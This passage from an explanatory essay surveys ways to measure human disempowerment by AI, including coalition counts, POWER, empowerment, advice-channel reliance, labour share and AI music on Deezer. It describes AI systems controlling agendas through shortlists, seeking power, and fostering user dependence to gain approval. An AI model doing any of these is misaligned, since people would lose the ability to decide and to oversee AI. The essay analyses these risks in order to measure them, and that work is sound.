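| All ten people together | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Under power concentration, humanity's total influence stays at 100 per cent, while the median person loses about 92 per cent of theirs. If half the spending shifts to AI systems, humanity loses half its influence, but the median person keeps six times as much as under power concentration. Which outcome looks better therefore depends on whether a researcher measures humanity's total influence or the median person's.

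Any measure therefore has to specify whose influence it counts. The scale from 0 to 1 in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not specify how influence is distributed, so it could give the same score before AI and under power concentration. Garfinkel's claim about the most powerful people would not capture the change either, because the rich owner's influence more than doubles. Spending is also only one kind of influence. If the nine could still outvote the owner and tax the capital, they would have much more influence than the table suggests.

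### What happened to the landowners

Davidson's argument depends on owners keeping what they own. Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, thinks they probably wouldn't, and gives the example of Europe's landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital, mainly farmland, and controlled politics. Factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment, so the aristocrats seemed well placed to profit from them. But within a century or two they had become minor players, and in many countries this happened without violence.

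One reason was that the new wealth took a different form. Landowners knew what a field would yield but not what a factory on the same site could earn, so they could not charge industrialists the full value of the land. Spreading their investments widely wouldn't have solved this, because much of the growth came from new firms that needed little outside money. Millidge adds that managers know far more about a business than its shareholders do. Owners could therefore lose practical control of AI-run companies long before they lost their shares.

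Someone replying to Davidson noted that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Davidson answered that this favoured the people who were allowed to invest, not AI systems, which would face the same barriers.

Millidge also argues that even a small leak would eventually drain the owners' share. If newcomers capture a fraction $\ell$ of the value in each round of growth, the original owners' share after $n$ rounds is

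$$s_n = (1-\ell)^n.$$

With a leak of 1 per cent, the owners lose half their share after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value in practice. If they captured exactly half, they would be down to about 3 per cent after five rounds.

This calculation assumes value never flows back to people. Suppose people also recover a fraction $r$ of what AI systems hold in each round, perhaps through taxes. The human share then settles at $r/(r+\ell)$ instead of falling towards zero. If 1 per cent leaks out each round and people recover 3 per cent, they keep 75 per cent of the capital. Davidson's taxes could therefore make up for Millidge's leak, as long as governments kept collecting them and people controlled the money.

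Some of Millidge's readers objected that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied that only a tiny fraction of the old landowning class survives as such. Millidge agrees that many of the heirs live better than their ancestors did, but neither the objection nor the reply settles whether they kept their power. A stronger objection is that the aristocrats lost out to people with interests of their own. If AI systems worked entirely for their owners, the owners would be like aristocrats with a loyal workforce of industrialists, who might well have kept their share. Millidge's argument therefore depends on AI systems keeping some of the gains for themselves. He sees little direct economic reason to build such systems, but expects them to appear eventually through mistakes, malice or a gradual increase in autonomy.

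The fall of the aristocracy also moved influence from a few people to many, so the median person gained. If AI systems took over from human owners, the median person might gain nothing.

Kulveit, replying to Davidson, doubted that ownership and taxes would be enough even if people kept both on paper. Both depend on state enforcement, and people may have little say over income collected in their name. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer decides how to use most of the revenue. Another reader pointed out that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown after they defied Parliament. If AI systems gained power over people the way Parliament gained it over kings, the change might not be gradual.

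## Formal measures of who can decide and what people can bring about

The British king formally appoints the prime minister, but the House of Commons can bring down anyone he picks. A researcher can find out who holds power in an institution by asking whose agreement would be enough to settle a decision. A group whose agreement is enough is a *decisive coalition*. It is *minimal* if losing any one member would stop it being decisive.

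Decisive coalitions are a standard tool of social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' conflicting preferences into a single decision. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies the theory to AI development and finds collective decisions at many stages. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) applies the theory to the loss of human influence. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux is a policy researcher at RAND, an American research organisation.

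Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, including how many members are human. They also describe three ways AI can reduce people's influence. An institution can remove people from a decision (human disenfranchisement) or give AI systems a share in making it (AI enfranchisement), and an AI system can shape which options reach the people who decide (agenda control).

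### A committee of five

Suppose a hospital trust has a committee of five people that decides by majority. Any three members can settle a matter, and there are ten ways to choose three from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. The trust then starts giving seats to AI systems.

| AI seats | Coalitions of three humans | Two humans, one AI | One human, two AIs | Three AIs |
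|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI seats, the three remaining people can still pass a motion that both AI systems oppose, but only if all three agree. With three AI seats, the two remaining people need a vote from at least one AI system to pass a motion, while the AI systems can pass any motion they all support.

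The average number of humans in a minimal coalition falls by 0.6 each time an AI system takes a seat. When the third AI system takes a seat, people lose the ability to decide by themselves. This change would not stand out if the trust tracked only the average, but it is obvious in the full distribution.

Removing people produces a different pattern. If the trust cuts the committee from five people to three, the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three, and each needs two members instead of three. If it cuts the committee to one person, there is one coalition with one member. The number and size of the coalitions reveal this concentration of power, but a researcher who checked only for AI members would miss it because every coalition is still entirely human.

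The counts leave out how members tend to vote. Suppose a committee has three people and two AI systems, and each member votes as if by tossing a coin. Each person then has a 37.5 per cent chance of casting the deciding vote, the same as on an all-human committee. If the two AI systems are instead copies of one model and always agree, a person's vote decides the matter only when the other two people both oppose the AI systems, which happens 25 per cent of the time. The AI pair could change the result by switching sides whenever the three people disagree, which happens 75 per cent of the time. The minimal coalitions are the same in both cases, so whoever counts them should also find out which seats run on the same model.

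Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters such as military operations and critical infrastructure. A minimum would rule out the all-AI coalition that becomes possible with the third AI seat, but it would not always be enough. If the committee needed four votes out of five, two AI seats would leave at least two people in every minimal coalition, but the three people could not pass anything that both AI systems opposed. A better rule for such a committee would require that people can reach a decision without any AI votes.

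### One coalition that decides everything

The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. People outside it have no say, because its members can settle everything without them and nothing can pass unless its members agree. Moon and Boudreaux propose this end state as a reference point, so that an institution can track how close it has come to it.

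Taken literally, though, the definition also covers some harmless arrangements. A jury that must be unanimous has a single minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, and none of them has lost any influence. An absolute monarchy also has just one, the monarch alone. So a researcher who finds a single coalition still has to check who is in it.

The structure doesn't make the loss permanent either. Francisco Franco ruled Spain as a dictator until he died in 1975. King Juan Carlos inherited most of Franco's powers and helped to give them up, and in 1978 Spaniards approved a democratic constitution.

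In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover their influence from AI. The AI systems would have to choose to hand it back, people might no longer have the skills to govern, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. In Spain, too, rulers had to give up power, and this didn't stop people from recovering their influence. Lost skills and the cost of removal are more distinctive of AI, since Spain still had plenty of people who could run a ministry or draft a law. An institution would learn more about how near it was to a point of no return by testing whether its staff could take decisions back than by counting coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend this kind of test.

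### Twenty sites cut to three

Suppose the committee has five human members again and must choose one of twenty possible sites for a new hospital. An AI system reads the surveys and sends the committee a shortlist of three.

All the counts are the same as before the AI system arrived. The committee still has ten minimal coalitions of three people each. But the AI system could get the site it favours by listing it beside two that flood every winter, and the minutes would record a unanimous human vote.

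Boudreaux considers agenda control the most subtle of the three routes and calls it "practically invisible". People are unlikely to ask about an option they have never heard of.

Coalition counts can still reflect agenda control if the researcher treats the AI system as a member. A site wins only if the AI system lists it and three people vote for it. There are still ten minimal coalitions, but each now has four members. The AI system belongs to all ten, while each person belongs to six.

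This calculation assumes that the shortlist is final. If any three members can demand the full list, they can choose any of the twenty sites, and the AI system has no veto. The right to demand the full list matters little if nobody uses it, so for one decision in ten the committee might ask its staff to draw up a rival shortlist without AI. If the AI system's list repeatedly left out the staff's favourite sites, the members would have a reason to ask why.

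### The best result within reach

Coalition counts show who can make a choice, but they don't measure how much that choice can achieve. If only one of the twenty sites were within the trust's budget, its ten minimal coalitions would have nothing to decide. AI researchers have other measures of how much people can achieve through their choices.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, were thinking about machines. They wanted to know whether a highly capable AI agent would tend to seek power whatever its goal happened to be. They proved that in many simple environments it would, because for most goals the best plan keeps a range of options open. To prove this they needed a definition of power, and they chose the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, POWER, is

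$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the agent's present situation. $R$ is a possible goal, written as a reward for being in each situation, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which goals are drawn. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent could collect for that goal from $s$ onwards, where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ so that the agent gets no credit for its present situation. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step. POWER is therefore the best result the agent could achieve, averaged over the goals in $\mathcal{D}$.

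Suppose a patient can choose among four hospitals and will stay with the one she picks. Each hospital's value to her is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The expected value of the best of $n$ such numbers is $n/(n+1)$, so with four hospitals her POWER is 0.8. If an automated system starts assigning her to one hospital, her POWER falls to 0.5.

The score falls more when people lose one of their last few options. Going from four hospitals to three lowers it by 0.05, while going from two to one lowers it by 0.17. This seems about right for hospitals, since few patients would mind losing one out of twenty.

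More oddly, a patient with no choice still scores 0.5, because she gets an average hospital by luck and POWER counts that luck. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, the paper on a person and an AI adviser, rejects POWER partly because a measure of power should track people's ability to change outcomes, not how good the outcomes happen to be. A researcher could correct for this in the hospital example by subtracting 0.5 from every score.

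POWER also depends on the distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal considered rewards being shut down, an agent that has been shut down gets the highest possible score. Choosing which goals to average over is therefore a value judgement.

### Influence in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure in 2005 that needs no list of goals. They called it *empowerment*. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and no plans to buy one. Owning it leaves them better prepared for whatever they may want later. Empowerment is meant to capture this kind of preparedness:

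$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S').$$

$A$ is what the person does, $S'$ is the situation they later perceive, and $I(A;S')$ is the mutual information between the two, or how much the result reveals about the action. The formula takes the highest value over every possible way $p(a)$ of choosing actions, because empowerment concerns what people could do, whether or not they do it. The score is the amount of information, in bits, that the person could reliably send to their future self through the effects of their actions on the world.

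If each action always leads to the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can reach. The patient has 2 bits of empowerment with four hospitals and $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits with one, so this measure doesn't count luck as empowerment.

Results are less certain in most offices. Suppose a claimant can ask for a payment weekly or monthly, and clerks enter the wrong one 11 per cent of the time. Her empowerment is then 0.5 bits instead of 1. If the clerks are wrong half the time, it is 0, because her request makes no difference. If they are wrong every time, it is again 1 bit, the same as if they were always right, because her request still fully determines the result.

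Turner and colleagues instead object that the researcher has to choose how many steps ahead to look. In one of their examples, the score keeps changing depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never settles on one value.

Both measures do register the shortlist of hospital sites. If the AI system picks the three sites at random, the expected value of the best site falls from 0.95 to 0.75, and the committee's empowerment falls from 4.3 bits to 1.6. But to calculate either loss, a researcher has to know that there were originally twenty sites.

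### A remote control with no labels

A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, raises an objection to both measures. Suppose an AI gives someone a remote control for the universe but doesn't explain the buttons. The person would have enormous power by either measure but very little in practice.

For example, if a remote has eight buttons that each produce a different result, the person's POWER is 0.89 and their empowerment is 3 bits. But someone who doesn't know what any button does can only press one at random, so they should expect a result worth 0.5, the same as with a single-button remote.

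Turner and colleagues noticed a similar problem with lotteries. A buyer is free to choose the winning ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that the buyer has the power to win. In an appendix, they measure power by the best plan the agent knows about rather than the best plan that exists. For a remote with five buttons, this gives 0.5 to someone who knows nothing, 0.75 to someone who picks the best of the three buttons they understand, and 0.83 to someone who understands all five.

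Empowerment can be corrected in a similar way for what an agent knows. Salge and colleagues distinguish between an agent that knows the state of the world and one that doesn't. Suppose a remote has four buttons that do four different things, and somebody rewires it at random every morning. A user who can see the day's wiring has 2 bits of empowerment, while a user who can't has 0, because for them every button is equally likely to do any of the four things.

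So the objection can be met, but only by finding out what people know as well as what they can do. The post suggests checking how well people can predict a system's behaviour. One commenter compares a piano with software for editing raw sound waves. The software can produce any sound and the piano only a narrow range, but far more people could compose something on the piano.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves with two examples that labels would not solve everything. In the first, a person has four possible goals and three moves. One assistant offers a board of seven switches and blocks every route to the goals. On each move the person can flip one switch or none, which makes eight choices, so three moves give 9 bits of empowerment. Another assistant freezes the switches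 and opens the routes. The person can then reach any goal, but can vary only which goal they reach and when, so their empowerment is 3.7 bits. An assistant that tried to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore choose the switchboard and leave them unable to reach any of their goals. By the same measure, a government website with hundreds of display settings and no way to appeal would score very well.

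One remedy is to count only the results that people care about. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" to select the parts of the future an agent wants to control. If the sensor leaves out the switches, the switchboard scores 0.

That would not help with the second example, in which the interface mixes up the goals. A person with two goals originally succeeds 90 per cent of the time at whichever one they pursue. Then somebody swaps the connections, so that pursuing either goal leads to the other and the person never succeeds. An observer can still work out the person's goal from the result as well as before, so a measure based on information alone does not change.

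Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that any guarantee about people's power has to start from whether they can attain their goals. They propose a statistic that the operator of an AI system could calculate from its records. If $P$ is how often people get what they were trying to get, and $q$ is how often they would get it by chance, the statistic is

$$d=P\,\big[\log_2 P-\log_2 q\big]+(1-P)\,\big[\log_2(1-P)-\log_2(1-q)\big].$$

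Suppose a benefits office offers four kinds of support and every claim ends in one of them, so that $q$ is 25 per cent. The statistic is 1.37 bits if claimants get the kind they wanted 90 per cent of the time, 0.21 if they get it half the time, and 0 if they get it 25 per cent of the time. If they never get it, the statistic rises again to 0.42, for the same reason that the perverse clerks got the maximum score. Anyone who uses the statistic should therefore publish the success rate beside it.

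The comparison with chance, like the gap between winners' and losers' election pledges, distinguishes influence from satisfaction. An office that gave everyone the same popular benefit would please most claimants, but their requests would have no effect.

So far Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have tried their measures only in simulations, using 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each. In about 58 per cent of the environments, far more than expected by chance, the situation with the most empowerment was also the one where results revealed most about the person's goal. But these environments contained no useless switches or swapped connections, so the measures could agree much less often in a real system.

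### A person who relies on an adviser

What the hospital committee can achieve depends on the objective of the AI system that writes its shortlist. If the system uses the members' preferences to select the three best sites, the shortlist includes the best of all twenty, which has an expected value of 0.95. If it selects the three worst, the best of them has an expected value of 0.14. The committee has three options and 1.6 bits of empowerment in both cases.

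*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, by Adam Oberman of McGill University, handles this by asking what a person can guarantee no matter what the adviser does. Its example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later, she follows it turn by turn and could not work out the route herself. Her goals have not changed, but she has lost the habit of overruling it.

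The model calls the driver's reliance $\varepsilon$. This is the share of her behaviour that follows the advice, and the rest is what she would have chosen without it. Her guarantee is

$$W_{u_0}(x,\varepsilon)=\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma}V^{\pi,\sigma}_{u_0}(x,\varepsilon).$$

She picks the best plan $\pi$ for the times when she acts on her own, and the adviser responds with the most damaging messages $\sigma$. The value $V$ depends on her situation $x$ and her original goals $u_0$. By the same standard, the committee with the final shortlist can guarantee only 0.14, however helpful its AI system has been so far.

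The paper's index of disempowerment, the gap between what she could once have attained alone and what she can expect now, splits into three parts:

$$Dis_t=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[V^{alone}_{u_0}(x_0)-V^{alone}_{u_0}(x_t)\big]}_{\text{displacement}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[V^{alone}_{u_0}(x_t)-W_{u_0}(x_t,\varepsilon_t)\big]}_{\text{channel}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[Ben_t\big]}_{\text{credit}}.$$

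Suppose the driver could have attained 100 on her own at the start. She then took the assistant's advice to move somewhere with confusing roads, where she could attain only 85 alone. The *displacement* is 15, the harm that past advice has done to her situation. Because she now follows most of what the assistant tells her, she could be sure of only 60 if it turned against her. The *channel* term is the difference between 85 and 60, which is 25. The assistant is helpful, so she can expect 95. The *credit* is the difference between this 95 and the 60 she is sure of, which is 35. Her index is 15 + 25 − 35 = 5.

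The low score of 5 depends on the assistant continuing to act in her interest. If a new owner turned it against her completely, the credit would vanish and the index would jump to 40 before she had changed anything about her life. Displacement and channel are more useful than the total for detecting a loss of influence early, because they already add up to 40 while the assistant still acts in her interest.

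Measuring people's power by what they can guarantee in the worst case is a harsh standard. A patient who does whatever an excellent surgeon recommends can guarantee very little, but most people would not call her disempowered. The paper accepts that using the worst case is a normative commitment. It draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people are unfree if someone has arbitrary power over them, even if that person never uses it. Someone who agrees with Pettit will also worry about the generous pension scheme that no vote can alter.

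Reliance changes with use. In the model it follows

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t),$$

where $\eta$ is how strongly a message builds reliance and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and nothing fades, a hundred such messages raise reliance from 0 to 63 per cent. If reliance also fades at a rate of 0.01, it never gets above 50 per cent.

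An adviser that seeks its user's approval may benefit from increasing the user's reliance, because people who trust it rate it more highly. In the paper's numerical example, a message that builds dependence immediately lowers the adviser's approval by 0.1. It also raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round, though each round counts 5 per cent less than the one before. These gains total about 0.097 over a session of fifteen rounds and about 0.102 over sixteen, so sending the message benefits the adviser only if the session lasts at least sixteen rounds.

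A regulator who measured reliance once, before release, would find none in either case. The adviser and its goals are the same in both, and only the length of the session differs. A firm limit on reliance would keep the channel term low, but it would not repair any displacement that had already happened. The driver's index therefore needs regular measurement, which a single test of the assistant cannot replace.

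### What a researcher would need

| Measure | What a researcher has to know | How far the work has got |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal coalitions | The voting rule, who fills each seat and who controls the list of options | Easy to count from formal rules; RAND is developing audits for AI |
| POWER | Every situation, where each action leads, and which goals to average over | Small simulated worlds |
| Empowerment | How likely each action is to produce each result | Simulations and a basic demonstration on a robot dog |
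| Success compared with chance | What each person wanted and whether they got it | Simulations |
| Advice-channel index | The person's original goals, what they could do alone, how far they follow advice and the worst advice they could get | Worked examples |

Nobody seems to have used any of these measures to track AI's effect on human influence in a real institution. Coalitions are the easiest place to start. A resolution of the United Nations Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Ignoring abstentions, every minimal winning coalition contains the five permanent members and four of the ten elected ones, so there are 210 of them. Each permanent member belongs to all 210 and each elected member to 84. These counts can be worked out from the voting rules alone in a few minutes.

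All 210 coalitions are made up of states with human representatives, and that would still be true if every delegation asked the same AI system how to vote and followed its advice. A count based on the rules measures formal authority, so it could stay the same while people lost effective control. Researchers would also need evidence of what happens in practice, such as how often officials override AI advice and whether they notice deliberate errors.

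Empowerment is much harder to calculate for an institution. Salge and colleagues stress that the researcher needs to know what actions *cause*. Suppose claimants who appeal get more money than those who don't. Appealing may work, or people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal and the office would have corrected its mistakes anyway. A researcher could separate these explanations by offering help with appeals to randomly chosen claimants. Even then, the number of possible action sequences grows quickly. A person with five possible actions at each step has 3,125 ways to take five steps and almost ten million ways to take ten.

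There is also no simple way to add up people's scores. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention an experiment in which an AI assistant that tried to maximise one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of the test environments. Likewise, a benefits office could give claimants who use its AI assistant more influence by letting them jump the queue, but this would reduce everyone else's influence. Coalition counts avoid this problem because they describe the whole group.

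In June 2026, RAND was still developing what Boudreaux calls "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to check how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Comparing people's success with chance may be quicker to try, since online services already record a great deal about what users ask for and receive. But what people request can differ from what they want. If a claimant wants to speak to a human official and the menu has no such option, she will pick something else, and the log will record her request as met. To learn people's goals, the office would have to ask what they wanted before they saw the menu.

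## What indicators of the economy, culture and government show

Few institutions keep the records needed for the formal measures, so researchers studying a whole society have to rely on indicators, which are quantities that track something they cannot observe directly. Kulveit and colleagues propose about a dozen for the economy, culture and government.

Some of these indicators measure dependence on people, some measure the use of AI, and a few measure human influence. In a tax office, for example, the number of clerks shows how much the office depends on people. The share of letters that AI drafts shows how much the office uses AI. The share of wrong bills that taxpayers get corrected shows how much influence taxpayers have. Taxpayers might get more mistakes corrected than before even if the office dismissed half its clerks and let AI draft every letter.

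EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out that Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario and offer no evidence of a society-wide loss of control. They also do not say what level of any indicator should prompt action.

### Labour's share of income

The best-known economic indicator is labour's share of income, the part of an economy's income paid to people for their work. In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues described the American share as stable at around 60 per cent. By autumn 2026 two official American measures of it were at record lows.

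| Measure | Whose pay counts | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share, US businesses outside farming | Employees and the self-employed | 53.0% (third quarter of 2026) | About 56.5% in 2017 |
| Compensation as a share of US gross domestic income | Employees only | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) | At least half in every year since 1929 |
| Global labour share of GDP | Employees and the self-employed | 52.6% (2025) | 53.0% (2015) |

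The 53.0 per cent comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and is the lowest figure in a series that starts in 1947. The 49.6 per cent comes from International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), which says 2026 is on course to be the first year on record in which employees receive less than half of the country's income. The global figure has changed much less. The United Nations' *Reduced inequalities* gives the figure for 2015, and Roadblock Radio gives the one for 2025.

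The paper's figure of 60 and the bureau's 53 come from different datasets, so the gap doesn't show that American workers have lost seven points since the paper came out. The bureau's figure leaves out government, charities and households, and covers about 76 per cent of GDP. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains that the international series adds an estimate of what the self-employed earn by working, while the American compensation figure leaves that income out. A country's compensation share would therefore fall if many employees became freelancers, even if everyone earned the same as before.

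Comparing a series with its own past is safer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) gives the labour share as an index with 2017 set at 100. The index was 93.7 in the third quarter of 2026, when the share was 53.0 per cent. That implies a share of about 56.5 per cent in 2017 and a fall of three and a half percentage points in nine years.

Changes from one quarter to the next mean much less, because the bureau keeps revising the figures. Hiring Lab reported a share of 54.1 per cent for the first quarter of 2026. By the time GDN Online covered the next release, the bureau had cut that to 53.7, and the current index implies 54.0. The bureau first put the second quarter at 52.9 per cent, but the index now implies 53.4, so the third quarter's 53.0 is the record low. A movement of half a point could therefore disappear in the next release, but the fall since 2017 is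 too large for revisions of this size to erase.

AI may have little to do with the fall in workers' share of income. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) compares the fall since the pandemic with earlier ones and, according to S&P Global (2026), concludes that the same forces within industries drove them all. Richard Audoly, an economist at the New York Fed, said the share seemed to be falling across all industries. If AI were the main cause, the share should fall first in industries such as software and insurance, where AI can already do much of the work, and only later in restaurants and construction. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions, globalisation and automation, with AI as a possible further cause.

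Some of the decline in the measured labour share occurs because the same people receive their income in a different form. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, a post on the economics blog econjared, describes research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on American businesses that changed their legal form to pay less tax. An owner who used to draw a salary can now take the same money as profit, which lowers the measured labour share even though the owner is still doing the same job.

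The labour share mixes firms' dependence on workers with workers' bargaining power, and nobody can separate the two using the share alone. A firm could need its staff as much as ever but pay them less because their union had collapsed, or need them less but pay them the same because a contract required it. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) treats the share as a barometer of whether labour or capital has the upper hand, and on that reading it tracks influence.

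Workers can earn more even as labour's share of income falls, because a smaller share of a larger economy can still be more money. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the falling share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output by more than enough to compensate. Autor and Kausik expect further automation to raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, though they also expect social and political trouble from the shift. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, real hourly pay in the United States rose by 1.0 per cent while labour's share fell by almost a percentage point. Either ordinary automation or the early stages of relative disempowerment would produce this pattern.

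Hours worked are a better guide to whether firms still need people. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours in American businesses outside farming have grown by 0.4 per cent a year since the end of 2019. In the latest year, hours grew by 0.2 per cent while output grew by 2.3 per cent. Firms are producing more with hardly any extra human work, but they do not yet need less of it in total.

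### What AI earns, decides and spends

Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from both labour and capital. National accounts have no such category. If a bank replaces a clerk with a rented AI model, the clerk's former pay becomes profit for the bank and revenue for the AI company, which then goes to shareholders, engineers, power stations and chip makers. To measure AI's share, statisticians would have to decide which of these payments to count.

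Hardware spending is a poor substitute. Fortune (2026) reports that American net imports of large computers, mainly servers for AI, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, against roughly $50 billion a year through 2023. The summer rate is about 1.4 per cent of a $33 trillion economy. But the accounts add an imported server to investment and subtract it as an import, so its net contribution to GDP is zero. The servers therefore don't show up in GDP growth, though they are counted in investment before they have done any work. At best, either figure would track AI use rather than human influence. If people own the servers and decide how to use them, AI could produce half of GDP without taking any influence from humanity as a whole.

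The share of major company decisions made mainly by AI would be a more direct indicator of influence, but nobody seems to have measured it. Surveys of executives give a rough idea. Kelly Education, citing a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that 69 per cent of senior leaders use AI at work for less than an hour a week and that 28 per cent do not use it at all. At that level of use, most of them are probably not handing their decisions to a chatbot, but they may still be choosing among options that AI prepared at lower levels of the company, as the hospital committee did with its shortlist of sites.

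Kelly Education also reports a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 72 per cent of chief executives called themselves the main decision-maker on AI in their organisation, so humans still seem to decide whether to adopt it. But half said they feared for their jobs if they got their AI strategy wrong, and 94 per cent planned to keep investing in AI even if it did not pay off in 2026. This is some evidence for the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

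To measure human influence over company decisions properly, researchers could examine every factory closure and acquisition above a certain size at a sample of firms. They would record who proposed each one, who could have stopped it, and how often the board rejected the software's recommendations. A rejection rate near zero would not prove that the board had lost influence, since the advice may have been good. Researchers could plant a few bad recommendations to test whether the board could still tell good advice from bad.

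Evidence from inside companies is more developed for ordinary staff than for boards. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) presents the findings of a Massachusetts Institute of Technology working group on generative AI and jobs, which studied more than twenty companies in healthcare and life sciences, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and real estate. In the uses of AI the group examined, workers spent more of their time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand, according to EconoTimes. The group found no consistent pattern in whether the jobs came to require more or less skill.

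Supervising AI could give workers more influence or less. Suppose an insurance clerk used to decide 20 claims a day and now oversees a system that decides 400. If she reads the difficult ones and reverses the bad decisions, she controls twenty times as many outcomes. If she has only a few seconds for each and approves them all, she controls none. The MIT finding shows that companies still employ such workers and use more AI, which is evidence about dependence and AI use. To find out whether supervisors keep effective control, researchers have to watch them work. A study of twenty-odd companies also can't show how common the change is across an economy.

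Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision. No public data series on this seems to exist, and one would be hard to define. For years, advertisers have let software bid for space on web pages in auctions that last a fraction of a second. A person sets the budget, the audience and the highest price but doesn't approve each bid. If this spending counts as unsupervised, the total was already very large before people began to worry about gradual disempowerment. But a definition that excludes it might also exclude an AI agent with a monthly allowance and permission to buy whatever its user needs.

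One way to draw the line is by how much the human instructions leave the AI to decide. An instruction to reorder printer paper when stocks run low leaves it almost nothing to decide, while an instruction to run the purchasing department leaves it nearly everything. Visa and Mastercard both announced systems in 2025 that let a card network recognise payments by AI agents, so they may soon have raw totals for these payments. To draw the line this way, the networks would also need to know what each user had told the agent to do.

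### Half the uploads, a fiftieth of the listening

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much widely consumed cultural content comes mainly from AI. Since 2025, the music service Deezer has published figures that show why the words "widely consumed" matter. It uses its own software to detect tracks generated entirely by AI.

Deezer (2025) received over 30,000 AI-generated tracks a day in September 2025, 28 per cent of all the tracks delivered to it. By November the figures were 50,000 and 34 per cent (Deezer, 2025). *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (Deezer, 2026) gives the share for April 2026. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that by October the share had passed half on peak days, with nearly 90,000 AI tracks arriving daily. If this trend continued in a straight line, AI would be expected to have taken over music by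 about 2028.

Wendel reports that fully AI-generated tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Fraudsters produce many of these streams by uploading tracks and using software to play them, hoping to collect royalties. Up to 85 per cent of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If the same were true in 2026, real people listening to AI tracks would account for as little as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams.

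The upload share is misleading in another way, which the daily counts reveal.

| Month | AI tracks a day | AI share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | About 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | About 97,000 |
| October 2026 | 90,000 | 50% on peak days | About 90,000 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other two. AI uploads tripled, but the number of other tracks did not fall. On Deezer, AI music has so far arrived on top of human music without replacing it. (Some of the other tracks probably contain AI work too, because the counts cover only fully generated music, and Deezer's software may miss some of that.)

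One reasonable indicator suggests that AI already makes most new music, while another suggests that people barely listen to it. The listening figure is the better measure of influence, because a song that nobody hears has no effect on culture. But that figure also depends on Deezer's choice to keep AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. The company removed more than 42 million AI tracks from recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026. Its users may not want AI music, or they may not come across it.

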